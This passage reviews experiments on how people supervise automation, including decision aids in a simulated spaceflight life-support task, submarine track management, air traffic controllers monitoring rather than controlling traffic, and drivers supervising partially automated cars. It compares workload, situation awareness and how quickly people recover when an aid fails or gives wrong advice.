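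The daytime results also suggest that looking without noticing is not the whole explanation. The seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis by day had opened an average of 62% of the readings needed for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. Skipped checks could explain much of the problem here, whereas in the first Berlin experiment most people who erred had skipped nothing. Both lapses seem to occur, and it is unclear what determines which is more common. A display that forces people to open every reading would prevent only the skipped checks.

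### When the aid disappears

Students in the first Berlin experiment worked without their aid for the final 40 minutes. Whichever aid they had used, they diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and faster.

The students' checking may explain why they kept their skill even though the computer had diagnosed every fault for two hours. To confirm that a valve is leaking, a student has to open the same readings and make the same comparisons as someone diagnosing the leak from scratch, so checking was a form of practice. In the navigation experiment with the failing expert system, participants did decide more slowly afterwards, but nothing had obliged them to check the program's choice in this way.

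From the first block to the last, however, students who had carried out the repair steps themselves got much better at keeping the oxygen within limits during a fault, while students whose aid had carried out the steps got slightly worse. The difference was statistically significant when the experimenters combined the two groups that had acted by hand, but Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak.

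Most of the gap between these students and the other groups came from the other groups' improvement rather than from a loss of skill. The other groups had spent the session stabilising a faulty subsystem by hand, once for each fault, while the group with the most automated aid had watched. The gap therefore largely reflects the practice confound that also affected the navigation and target-clearing experiments. An employer might not care about the distinction, since an operator who never learned to stabilise the oxygen is as unprepared as one who has forgotten how. But the distinction affects the remedy, because practice by hand before or between automated periods should remove a gap caused by missing practice.

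In the sleep-loss experiment, students whose aid had carried out the repairs diagnosed faults more slowly after losing it at night than after losing it by day. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults showed no such difference. While it worked, the more automated aid had also protected tired students' performance better, as the lumberjack tradeoff predicts. However, the statistical evidence was borderline, and no group worked by hand all night.

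### More automation, better recovery?

The result of an earlier experiment with essentially the same task suggests the opposite. In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) compared three levels of support. At the low level, the computer offered a guide to finding faults. At the medium level, it gave a diagnosis and recommended how to recover. At the high level, it carried out the recovery itself, subject to the operator's approval or veto. The support failed completely on 10% of the trials.

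When the decision aid failed, people took longer to identify faults, and the slowdown was worse at the medium level of automation than at the high one. Lorenz and colleagues looked at which information people had opened while the aid was working, and found that those at the high level, who did not have to carry out the recovery, had used some of the time to examine the fault. The researchers concluded that a designer worried about situation awareness need not always choose less automation, as long as the display makes it easy to look things up.

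In the later Berlin experiment, by contrast, people with the most automated aid confirmed the diagnosis sooner and did less of the most complicated checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the design of the aids may explain the difference. The high-level aid in the 2002 experiment waited a fixed interval for the operator to veto its plan, so operators gained nothing by hurrying and had time to look around. The Berlin aid acted as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis, which rewarded haste. They add that strong practice effects make the 2002 result hard to interpret.

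If the waiting period is the explanation, an aid that "carries out the action if the person agrees" can give people two quite different jobs, depending on whether agreeing quickly saves time. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same aid and adding a compulsory wait for one group.

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found a more conventional tradeoff. Their 36 participants operated a simulated robotic arm in space. One kind of automation recommended which camera views to use, and another helped to control the arm's path. As long as the automation worked, people performed better and had a lower workload the more it chose and acted for them instead of only supplying information. When the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed, performance suffered severely.

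Failures of this kind test detection and takeover together, because a person has to notice that the arm is heading for an obstacle and then steer it away in time. Late detection leaves less time for steering. Li and colleagues mention that failures can go unnoticed or become hard to recover from, and they recommend a medium stage of automation. In the life-support task, an alarm always signalled the fault and nothing was about to collide, which may be one reason recovery was easier there.

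### Wrong advice about ice and in military command

The Berlin students followed a bad diagnosis about equally often whichever aid they had. Two earlier studies described by Manzey and colleagues found that the kind of aid did matter.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied how pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the aircraft. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The two conditions can require opposite control movements, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other may make things worse. One aid showed the pilot where the ice was, and a second also recommended what to do.

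Both aids helped pilots considerably when their advice was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and performance fell more between accurate and inaccurate advice with the aid that recommended actions. The pilots could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice was wrong, but often followed it anyway. The feel of the controls may be one reason why people who steered in the tracking experiments noticed changes sooner, but having their hands on the controls did not protect these pilots from bad advice.

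Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared an aid that supplied information with three that supported the decision itself, using simulated command-and-control decisions. People given wrong advice were less accurate than people working unaided, and the loss was greatest when the aid named a single best decision.

The difference from Berlin may be partly due to the number of steps between the advice and the action. A pilot who is told only that there is ice on the tail still has to work out the right response, and may notice in the process that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft feels. A pilot who reads an instruction can skip that step. In the life-support task, every aid gave the same diagnosis, and the repair order followed directly from it, so the more automated aids removed little of the thinking that could have exposed the mistake. Time pressure may also have contributed,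 because a pilot in icing conditions has less time to check than a student with a slow leak.

Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found the same pattern when people judged whether aircraft were on course to come too close to each other. Compared with a manual group, people using the aid were more accurate when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong. The study used a computational model to distinguish between treating the advice as one more piece of evidence and letting it trigger the response directly. If people weigh the advice as evidence, strong evidence on the screen can still outweigh it, so good displays should help them more than people who simply press the button the aid indicates.

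### The simulated submarine

Loft's group in Western Australia has also run experiments on submarine track management. Participants track the vessels near a simulated submarine, classify them by how they move, mark when each comes closest and decide when to dive. The experiments included a group without automation and found few harmful effects after the automation stopped.

Chen and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments with automation that gathered and analysed information but left the decisions to the participant. When it was on all the time, people performed better and had less work to do, but they knew less about the situation. Still, none of the experiments found a significant return-to-manual deficit. While the automation was working, however, people did worse on a non-automated task that relied on the same information, presumably because they no longer gathered that information themselves.

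*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2019) compared an aid that only analysed information with one that recommended decisions. Late in the session, the experimenters either removed the automation without warning or had it give incorrect advice. Participants coped with the loss of either aid when they knew it had gone, and they also coped with incorrect advice from the aid that recommended decisions. That aid improved performance more than the other and did no further harm to situation awareness.

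The result for incorrect advice is the exception among the studies described here. The participants were students, as in Berlin, so expertise doesn't explain it. Vessels in the submarine task stay on the screen for some time, which may give people more chances to notice that a classification no longer fits.

Tatasciore and colleagues then compared automation that recommended how to classify vessels with automation that classified them itself. When the automation began making errors, people whose computer acted alone were less likely to notice than people who received recommendations. Just after the failure, the people whose computer had acted alone also classified vessels less accurately than people who had worked by hand all along. The researchers found no other deficit in performance after the return to manual work, so the loss seems to have been brief.

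Averages can hide people who recover badly, and designers would like to identify them in advance. In an air traffic study from Loft's group, rising trust slowed people's later return to manual work, but only among those whose trust was average or higher. However, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) cautions that the predictors differ between studies. It would therefore be premature to build a system that hands work back whenever its user's trust rises too high.

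### Where the costs appear and how long they last

Wrong advice did harm in most of these experiments, but losing the aid often did little or none. This pattern supports Bainbridge's recommendation that automatic systems should fail obviously. Losing an aid did clearer harm when it had taken over the physical steps as well as the thinking, though even then the students in the life-support experiment could still diagnose faults.

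The experiments give only rough evidence on how quickly performance recovers after an aid fails or is withdrawn. In the submarine task, accuracy fell just after the failure. The Berlin experimenters averaged each student's results over six faults, so a decline limited to the first fault without the aid would barely show. That first fault may be the one that matters for an operator who takes over during an emergency. The experiments also compare hours of automation with hours of manual work, and Manzey and colleagues warn that these comparisons may underestimate the effects of months or years of automation.

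| Task and aid | What failed | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life support, all three aids (Manzey and colleagues) | Wrong diagnosis | Manual group | Yes: 18 of 42 followed it |
| Life support, aid diagnoses or also lists actions (Manzey and colleagues) | Aid withdrawn | Manual group | None found |
| Life support, aid also acts (Manzey and colleagues) | Aid withdrawn | Manual group | Weak: poorer control of oxygen, no loss in diagnosis |
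| Life support at night, aid also acts | Aid withdrawn | Same students by day | Slower diagnosis, borderline evidence |
| Life support, three levels (Lorenz and colleagues) | Complete failure | Other levels of support | Yes: larger at the medium level than the high one |
| Robotic arm (Li and colleagues) | Path control or hazard avoidance | Other stages of automation | Severe at later stages |
| Aircraft icing (Sarter and Schroeder) | Wrong advice | Pilots without an aid | Yes: larger when the aid recommended actions |
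| Command and control (Rovira and colleagues) | Wrong advice | Manual group | Yes: largest with a single recommended decision |
| Aircraft conflicts (Loft) | Wrong advice | Manual group | Yes: more errors |
| Submarine, aid analyses information (Chen and colleagues) | Automation off | No automation | None found |
| Submarine, aid recommends decisions (2019 study) | Removed, or wrong advice | No automation | None found |
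| Submarine, automation classifies vessels (Tatasciore and colleagues) | Wrong classifications | No automation | Yes: lower accuracy just after the failure |

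## Air traffic controllers as monitors in simulated airspace

Most of the people in the decision-aid experiments were students with a few hours' training. Air traffic controllers supervise a changing situation on a screen for a living, so they should be less prone to the out-of-the-loop problem if experience protects against it.

An en route controller is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace that aircraft cross between airports. A label on the radar screen shows each aircraft's callsign, altitude and other details. The controller accepts aircraft from neighbouring sectors, clears pilots to climb or turn, and hands them on to the next sector. Her most important job is to keep aircraft apart. Under the American rules of the 1990s, two aircraft had to be at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (2,000 feet at high altitude). A conflict is a pair of aircraft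 that will break this rule if nobody acts.

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are flying toward the same point at right angles to each other, both at eight miles a minute, with 64 and 68 miles to go. They are more than 90 miles apart, but in about eight minutes they will pass within three miles of each other. A controller who has just cleared one of them to that altitude had a reason to check for other aircraft there, but with 15 aircraft to monitor, a controller who is only watching has to find this pair among 105 possible pairs.

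Free flight was a 1990s proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and change them in flight, while controllers watched and stepped in only if aircraft came into conflict. A paper by Christopher Wickens, who worked on the tracking experiments, in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1998) describes free flight as one of three proposed ways to cope with growing traffic, along with newer equipment and automation. Established air corridors took up only about 5% of the available airspace, so direct routes promised to save time and fuel.

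Under free flight, pilots rather than a machine take over the controllers' work. Controllers would still monitor a task they used to perform, but a pilot, unlike a machine that follows known rules, may turn for reasons the controllers can't see.

### Less control and less predictable traffic

Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, tested ten controllers from the Jacksonville centre in a simulation of one of its sectors. They kept traffic volume about the same and increased pilots' freedom in steps.

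| Condition | Routes | When a pilot wants to change course or altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Standard airways | Asks permission |
| Direct routes | Straight to the destination | Asks permission |
| Announced changes | Straight to the destination | Tells the controller and does it |
| Unannounced changes | Straight to the destination | Does it without telling the controller |

Storms and turbulence gave the simulated pilots reasons to change course, and each script contained 13 to 18 such changes. The controllers could overrule a pilot whenever safety required it. Each controller completed two runs in every condition, for a total of 80 runs.

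Aircraft came too close together 13 times, and seven of these errors happened when pilots changed course unannounced. The difference between conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and with so few errors the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers didn't measure how long controllers took to detect a conflict, so an error could mean that a controller overlooked the conflict, saw it too late or chose a poor solution.

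Controllers' situation awareness fell under free flight. When the experimenters froze the simulation and asked SAGAT questions, controllers placed fewer aircraft on a blank map in the two freest conditions than at baseline. In all three free-flight conditions, they were worse at identifying which sector an aircraft would enter next. Their knowledge of altitudes, speeds and headings did not differ significantly. This is similar to the navigation experiment, in which people retained facts better than their meaning. The report's summary also lists three losses of awareness concerning clearances as significant, but in the detailed results they fall just short of significance (p = 0.057 to 0.079).

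Passive monitoring does not easily explain these losses, because controllers made about as many radio calls, heading changes and altitude changes under free flight as at baseline. In the direct-routes condition, pilots still had to ask permission for everything, so controllers kept their full authority. Even so, they knew less about where aircraft were going next and which ones the weather would affect, and they reported a higher workload on the NASA-TLX.

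Endsley and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the traffic became less predictable. On standard airways, controllers know roughly where an aircraft will turn. Without those airways, they have to work harder and still understand the traffic less well. This explanation also fits the rise in workload, which would not be expected from monitoring alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people stop controlling, though it is good evidence about free flight.

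### Monitoring orderly traffic

A better test of monitoring takes control away from the controllers but keeps the traffic orderly. Willems and Truitt (1999) ran such a test in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, with 16 controllers from 12 centres who had been fully qualified for nine years on average. The controllers learned a fictional sector over four practice runs. Each then worked four half-hour runs, controlling traffic in two and monitoring it in two. One run of each kind had lighter traffic, with a new aircraft about every two minutes, and the other had heavier traffic, with one every minute.

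For the monitoring runs, the computer replayed traffic that an expert had controlled. Aircraft avoided each other without help and passed automatically to the next sector. The controllers could see everything they normally saw, but they gave no instructions to pilots.

During each run, an experimenter telephoned the controller with six questions. Three were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and three were about the future, such as which would reach a certain point first. The radar stayed on, so the questions measured how quickly controllers could find or work out an answer, rather than what they remembered, which is what SAGAT measures. A separate test at the end of the run measured memory by showing controllers the final positions of the aircraft without labels and asking them to put each label back.

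| Measure | Lighter traffic, controlling | Lighter traffic, monitoring | Heavier traffic, controlling | Heavier traffic, monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Seconds to answer about the present | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Seconds to answer about the future | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Labels put back correctly | 64% | 52% | 43% | 37% |

Monitoring reduced workload at both traffic levels, the opposite of what happened in the Jacksonville simulation. This supports the view that free flight had been demanding because traffic was unpredictable, not because of monitoring itself.

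Once they heard a question about the present situation, monitors took twice as long as active controllers to answer it, but only in heavier traffic. Controllers took longer to pick up the phone when they were controlling heavy traffic than when they were monitoring it, which suggests that they had less attention to spare while controlling. Being busier therefore can't explain why monitors answered more slowly. Active controllers seem to have already known more of the answer, or known where to look for it.

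Monitoring had no effect on controllers' performance on questions about the future. This fits poorly with the idea that people out of the loop mainly lose their sense of what will happen next. Perhaps all the controllers had to work out these answers from the screen, so already knowing the current situation helped less.

The evidence that monitors answered more slowly is weaker than the averages suggest. The statistical test treated the 48 answers in each condition as if they came from 48 people, but 16 people gave three each. Each condition also seems to have had its own traffic scenario with its own questions. If one of the three questions about heavy monitored traffic was hard, it could have produced much of the difference. Asking the same questions about the same traffic, with some people controlling it and others watching a replay, would remove this problem.

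In the memory test, monitors put back fewer labels than active controllers, by 12 percentage points in lighter traffic and six in heavier traffic, and the gap did not differ reliably between the two. Willems and Truitt suggest that active controllers had processed the traffic more deeply because they were making plans for it. But active controllers had also spent half an hour talking to the aircraft by callsign, and the test involved matching callsigns to positions, so some of their advantage may come from practice with the callsigns.

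Rantanen (1993), in *The Effect of Active and Passive Control*, also studied memory for traffic under manual control and monitoring, but tested them in separate experiments. Willems and Truitt's comparison is easier to interpret because the same controllers did both jobs.

In heavy traffic, controllers looked from one kind of object on the radar screen to another in a less predictable order when they were in control than when they were monitoring. Willems and Truitt suspect that active controllers look for whatever their plans require next, while monitors follow what happens on the screen. They did not measure plans directly, so this is a guess.

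The controllers didn't seem to notice that anything was wrong, and rated their awareness about as highly when monitoring as when controlling. In the Jacksonville simulation, controllers likewise thought they had performed equally well in every condition, but expert observers rated their performance lower in the two freest conditions. The controllers' ratings were almost unrelated to the observers' ratings.

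### Do monitors find conflicts later?

Willems and Truitt's experiment shows that controllers were less aware and remembered less when monitoring. It could not test whether a monitor would miss anything dangerous, because the aircraft in the monitoring runs never came into conflict.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) made the most direct comparison. Eighteen controllers worked in a simulation of free flight, under active control and passive monitoring, with moderate and high traffic. The experimenters recorded how accurately and how early the controllers detected potential conflicts, as well as their handling of aircraft entering and leaving the sector, workload and memory for aircraft positions. Passive monitoring and high traffic each made conflict detection worse. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft.

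This is the best evidence that the problem affects professionals doing something close to their own job, and it concerns the outcome that matters most for safety. It is also consistent with the slower answers in the other experiment. As a rough illustration, if a monitor needs six seconds instead of three to tell which of two aircraft is higher, checking ten pairs takes an extra half minute, during which each aircraft flies about four miles. In practice, nobody checks pairs one by one at a steady rate.

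It also suggests why traffic load might matter so much. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of possible conflicts. A monitor can check every pair in light traffic but has to decide which ones to ignore in heavy traffic, whereas a controller who has given the aircraft their altitudes can rule out many pairs from memory. But concluding that monitoring is harmless in moderate traffic would require evidence that its harmful effect disappears at the lower load, as it did for questions about the present in Willems and Truitt's experiment. Separate harmful effects of monitoring and traffic are not enough to show this.

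Endsley and Rodgers (1998) had controllers watch recordings of traffic and asked what they knew about it. Their knowledge had gaps, but nobody in the study controlled the same traffic, so there is no comparison to show whether watching caused them. Active controllers have large gaps too. In heavier traffic, Willems and Truitt's controllers put back only 37% of the labels when monitoring and only 43% when in charge.

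Some of these memory gaps may not matter. Willems and Truitt describe earlier work by Gronlund and colleagues, who found that controllers were poor at recalling exact altitudes and speeds but remembered the aircraft's positions relative to each other. A controller might forget that one aircraft is at 33,000 feet and another at 35,000 but still know that they are at different altitudes and will not collide. She would do badly on a memory test of exact altitudes, and her score would wrongly suggest that she had lost track of the aircraft.

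### Aids that look for conflicts

A controller can also keep her authority and let a computer search for conflicts. This automates the analysis of information and leaves the decision to her, which looks safer than free flight.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in simulated free flight. When the aid worked, controllers performed better and had a lower workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting one particular conflict manually than with the aid. This would be expected if they had come to rely on the aid to show them where to look, but a single conflict provides little data.

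The later pooled analysis of automation experiments assigned this study effects of zero. If those zeros are meant to cover automation failures, they conflict with the paper's account that controllers with the aid did worse. The analysts may have used other measures from the study, or their scoring method may not have been able to register this kind of result. Either way, the zeros shouldn't count as evidence that the controllers coped well with a missed conflict.

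Sethumadhavan (2009) compared automation at each of the four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. After the automation failed, people took longer to detect an upcoming collision if it had handled any of the three later stages than if it had only acquired information. Lower situation awareness statistically accounted for the delay. This result is closer to Endsley and Kiris's than to that of the target-clearing experiment. As in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, though, the link doesn't show that poor awareness caused the delay.

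A more recent experiment complicates the idea that less automation is safer. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested 192 people on simulated conflict detection. A lower-degree aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left people to resolve the conflicts, while a higher-degree aid resolved them itself. Participants had one or both aids, and the automation failed once. The table compares how many people missed the failure with how many missed it when they had only the higher-degree aid.

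| Aid | What failed | People who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves conflicts | The resolving | Comparison group |
| Highlights and resolves | Only the resolving | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlights and resolves | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Highlights conflicts | The highlighting | 42 percentage points more |

When the automation failed to resolve a conflict but still highlighted it, people also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. The unresolved conflict was marked on the screen, so they had little searching to do.

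In the last row, people with the lower degree of automation coped much worse with a failure, although the lumberjack tradeoff predicts that they should cope better. Bowden and colleagues think that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. When an aid highlights conflicts, aircraft without a highlight seem safe to ignore. People whose computer resolved conflicts without highlighting them had no such guide and may have kept scanning the whole screen.

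If this is right, the degree of automation matters less here than whether the aid steers attention away from the fault. A designer could test a display that highlights conflicts but also prompts people to check a few unmarked pairs. All four groups had an aid, so the experiment can't show how much worse any of them did than people in active control.

The paper calls its subjects participants, never controllers. They were probably students, as in the submarine experiments from the same university, because a study of 192 working controllers would be unusual enough to mention. Professionals might have scanning habits that highlighting does not easily displace. But the controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment were professionals, and they were still worse at finding a conflict with an imperfect aid than with none.

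### What experience does and does not protect

Even experienced controllers can respond more slowly and remember less when they monitor traffic instead of controlling it. When monitoring, they put back fewer labels from memory in both light and heavy traffic, but they answered questions about the current situation more slowly only in heavy traffic. They were also worse at detecting conflicts.

Controllers' experience may still help them when they monitor. None of the comparisons between controlling and monitoring described here gave novices the same task, so it is unclear whether controllers lost less than novices would have. A novice might need 12 seconds to answer a question that took a monitoring controller six, or novices might lose less because they have fewer plans and habits to interrupt.

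Both large simulations also prevented controllers from using some of their expertise. Willems and Truitt used an invented sector, so controllers could not draw on years of experience with its traffic. Endsley and colleagues used a sector from the controllers' own centre, but direct routes removed its familiar traffic patterns. An experienced controller monitoring ordinary traffic in her own sector might do considerably better than either group.

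The controllers were also new to monitoring as a job. In the Jacksonville simulation, some of them learned within a few hours to ask pilots entering the sector what they intended to do, which made the traffic more predictable again. With months of practice, controllers might develop other such methods. But they wouldn't be controlling traffic during those months, and if Bainbridge is right, the skill they need to take over would probably fade. A half-hour simulation can't show which effect would be larger.

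One proposed safeguard is to let controllers take back the work whenever they feel they are losing track. Voluntary handovers helped the Army aviators in the flight-task experiment, but they would be less dependable here because Willems and Truitt's controllers did not feel they had lost track. Monitors are most likely to have fallen behind in heavy traffic, which is also a bad time to start catching up. It might therefore be safer to return control as soon as traffic begins to build, whether or not controllers think they need it.

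## Drivers and supervisors in driving simulators

Most participants in driving experiments have been driving for years. If they brake late after supervising an automated car, the reason can't be that they are new to braking or that the manual group had an extra hour of practice. Extra practice was a possible explanation in the navigation, target-clearing and life-support experiments. A simulator also lets the experimenter present the same hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, to both drivers and supervisors.

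Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and step in when the automation can't handle a situation. Highly automated driving lets the driver look away, because the car is supposed to warn her early enough if she has to take over.

Researchers have not always distinguished between the two. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reviewed simulator and road studies in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*. They counted any car that both steered and controlled its speed as highly automated, and compared such cars with manual driving and with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. Drivers using cruise control still have to look at the road every few seconds to steer, so they have little chance to do anything else.

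### What drivers do with the spare attention

The review found that drivers rated their workload at 43.5% of the maximum on average when driving manually, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% with highly automated driving. They also completed about 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car display with highly automated driving as when driving manually.

Much of the fall in workload comes from a few experiments. Young and Stanton ran six of the 15 that compared highly automated with manual driving. When the individual figures in the review are averaged, workload ratings fell from 61% to 15% in those six experiments and from 38% to 28% in the other nine.

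A later meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), found no overall difference across 41 studies with 1,482 participants. All the studies tested partial automation, and almost half took place on real roads. The analysis included heart rate, brain activity and reaction times as well as ratings. Taken alone, the ratings showed lower workload under automation only when drivers had a side task in both conditions. Perhaps drivers notice the effort automation saves only when they can use it for something else. But supervising a car that might fail also takes effort, which drivers who are free to look away don't have to make.

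Vasta and Biondi found a clearer effect on where people looked. Under partial automation, drivers looked at the road less and elsewhere more, by about half a standard deviation. For example, in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine and colleagues, 2024), 27 people drove a simulator past roadside billboards. They looked at the billboards more often and for longer when partial automation was on.

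Drivers in simulators took up considerably more side tasks under partial automation, but that result comes from three samples, and the road studies found no significant increase. People may be more careful in real traffic, or when an experimenter is sitting beside them. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the research on workload and side tasks, but not in that on glances.

### When supervising drivers notice more

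Drivers can also use their spare attention to watch the road. De Winter and colleagues describe two studies of military convoys in which drivers looked for objects along the route. In one, 12 drivers found 47% of the barrels, cones and other targets when the vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove. In the other, drivers took an average of 5.75 seconds to detect a target silhouette under automation and 7.45 seconds when driving. They were also better at telling targets from the background under automation.

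Adaptive cruise control has produced similar benefits. Ma and Kaber (2005) found that drivers using it scored 83% on SAGAT questions, compared with 68% for manual drivers. Each group had only nine people, but a follow-up study found a larger difference, 77% against 52%. Another simulator study found that drivers using cruise control noticed slightly more pedestrians walking into the road.

The benefit depends on what drivers attend to. In a small study by Barnard and Lai (2010), participants, who had visual side tasks, spotted 63% of roadside sheep and police cars under automation, compared with 77% when driving. De Winter and colleagues conclude that automation can improve situation awareness when drivers want to watch the road or are told to, and impairs it when they turn to something else.

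This is an advantage of automation, and it fits the target-clearing experiment, in which some of the students with the least to decide understood the situation best. It does not show that the same drivers would have been quicker to take over, because a person can be very good at spotting barrels without being ready to brake. The SAGAT results are more relevant to driving, but those drivers were still steering.

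### Slower responses to the same hazard

Merat and Jamson (2009), in *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, had 39 people drive one stretch of simulated road and supervise an automated car on another. They called the car "highly automated", although participants had to oversee it throughout. Three times on each stretch, the car ahead braked hard, for example because a vehicle had pulled out of a side road. Participants could see the cause about three seconds before the braking began.

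Drivers braked an average of 0.4 seconds after the car ahead, while supervisors took 1.9 seconds. The supervisors also came closer to the car in front, with a smallest gap of 1.6 seconds of travel, compared with 2.5 seconds for the drivers.

Some of the delay may have been a reasonable decision to wait. The automation could brake gently by itself, and the experimenters had told participants that an alarm would sound if this was not enough. When a vehicle emerged from the left, almost all the supervisors braked only after the alarm. A participant who trusted the alarm might have seen the danger at once and still left the braking to the car.

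In a Macquarie University experiment, participants covered about six kilometres in a driving simulator and rated their own situation awareness. George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues published the study in *Applied Ergonomics* in 2025, and Downes (2025) summarises it for the university in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*. Under automation, participants rated their awareness higher than active drivers did, but travelled further before reacting to hazards. They did so both for hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and for surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

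The drivers misjudged their awareness more than the air traffic controllers, who had rated theirs about as highly when monitoring traffic as when controlling it. A driver who feels more aware than usual has no reason to look harder or take back control. But distance is an imperfect measure of reaction time, because it also depends on speed. If active drivers slowed down as they approached a junction and the automated car did not, the supervisors would have travelled further even with the same reaction time.

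More automation does not always make drivers respond worse to failures. De Winter and colleagues report a simulator experiment by Strand and colleagues (2014) in which the car ahead braked hard and the automation failed without warning. Drivers of the highly automated car passed the last point at which they could avoid a collision 43% of the time, compared with 22% for drivers using adaptive cruise control. This agrees with the lumberjack tradeoff, but the comparison had no manual group, so it does not show how many drivers would have crashed without automation. In a similar test by Young (2000), however, nearly as many participants responded when the highly automated system failed (25 of 44) as when the cruise control failed (27 of 44).

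The time drivers have to take over makes a large difference. In one study in the review, the automation failed two seconds before a bend, and none of the five drivers kept the car on the road. In another, inattentive drivers got a warning five or seven seconds before reaching a stationary object and avoided it. The drivers with five seconds were less likely to check their mirrors and more likely to brake than to steer around it. Avoiding the collision therefore doesn't prove that they had regained full awareness of the traffic.

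### Eyes, hands and control

A supervising driver could brake late for a pedestrian because she is looking at her phone. She could also be watching the road but take longer to reach the controls because her hands are in her lap and her feet are on the floor. Or she could have her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel, and still be slow because she has been watching the car instead of controlling it. Only this last explanation would support the claim that passivity itself does harm. The others call for simpler remedies, such as a camera that checks where she is looking or a rule that she must hold the wheel.

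Looking away is enough to cause a delay. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues (2012), people watched a DVD for 32.5% of the time under highly automated driving and 2.6% in manual driving. When participants can look away like this, a late response is weak evidence about the effects of passivity. Merat and Jamson gave their supervisors no side task, but they didn't measure where people looked. In Strand's experiment, the drivers using cruise control had to steer, so they differed from the others in gaze and hand position as well as in how much they controlled.

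Hand position seems to matter too. Hussain and colleagues (2025) found that people supervising partial automation reacted faster to a silent failure with their hands on the wheel than with their hands off it, although neither group was steering. Holding the wheel may have shortened the movement they had to make, or let them feel the car's steering, as in the tracking experiments. It may also have reminded them that they were responsible for the car.

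Damböck and colleagues (2013) came closer to isolating passivity by measuring reaction time from the driver's first glance at the hazard. When the car ahead braked hard, drivers whose automation failed took 1.60 seconds from that glance to press the brake, compared with 0.85 seconds in manual driving. When a wild animal ran onto the road, the times were 1.51 and 0.94 seconds. This method excludes the time before drivers looked, but earlier distraction could still slow them, because a driver who has just looked up knows less about the traffic than one who has been watching. A foot resting on the floor also has further to move to the brake, which could add to the delay.

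### Seeing the hazard but acting later

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, measured seeing hazards and acting on them separately. Forty-eight regular drivers each did four simulated drives of about nine minutes through a town, two driving manually and two supervising Level 2 (partial) automation with their hands off the wheel. Half the drives were in daylight and half in darkness. The experimenters told participants that the automation could not detect or respond to hazards.

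Each drive included three hazards that required action: a pedestrian crossing from the left, another crossing from the right, and an oncoming car turning across the road. It also included three false alarms that began the same way but ended with the pedestrian stopping at the kerb or the car waiting.

An eye tracker recorded when each participant first looked at the pedestrian or car. In five of the six kinds of event, the time of this first look did not differ significantly between driving and supervising. In the sixth, in which a pedestrian on the left stopped at the kerb, supervisors looked earlier. Lee and colleagues suspect that this was chance, because the event in which the pedestrian did cross had looked identical up to that point and showed no such difference.

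The supervisors nevertheless acted later. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering response, measured from the moment the hazard became real. A negative time means that people acted before that moment.

| Hazard | Driving manually | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 seconds | 0.66 seconds |
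| Oncoming car turning | −1.64 seconds | −0.59 seconds |

At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13 metres in a second, so these delays could determine whether it stops in time. People looked at the hazards equally early, so late detection does not seem to explain the delays. But they may not have kept watching or understood what the pedestrian was about to do. Some students in the life-support experiments had similarly opened the right readings without taking them in.

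Having their hands off the wheel could explain part of the supervisors' delay, but it doesn't easily explain why they were also less likely to respond at all to the pedestrians who stopped at the kerb. The supervisors seem to have waited until the danger was definite. Lee and colleagues suggest that the supervisors may have expected the car to react, despite the warning that it could not. They compare this with a study by Victor and colleagues (2018), in which drivers wrongly predicted what their automated car would do even with their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel.

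The instructions may also explain why supervisors waited to brake. Participants had to keep the automation engaged as much as possible, and touching the brake switched it off. A manual driver loses nothing by slowing a little for a pedestrian who might step out, but a supervisor who did the same had to turn the system back on afterward. Supervisors who waited were therefore partly following instructions. A fairer test would let supervisors slow the car without switching off the automation.

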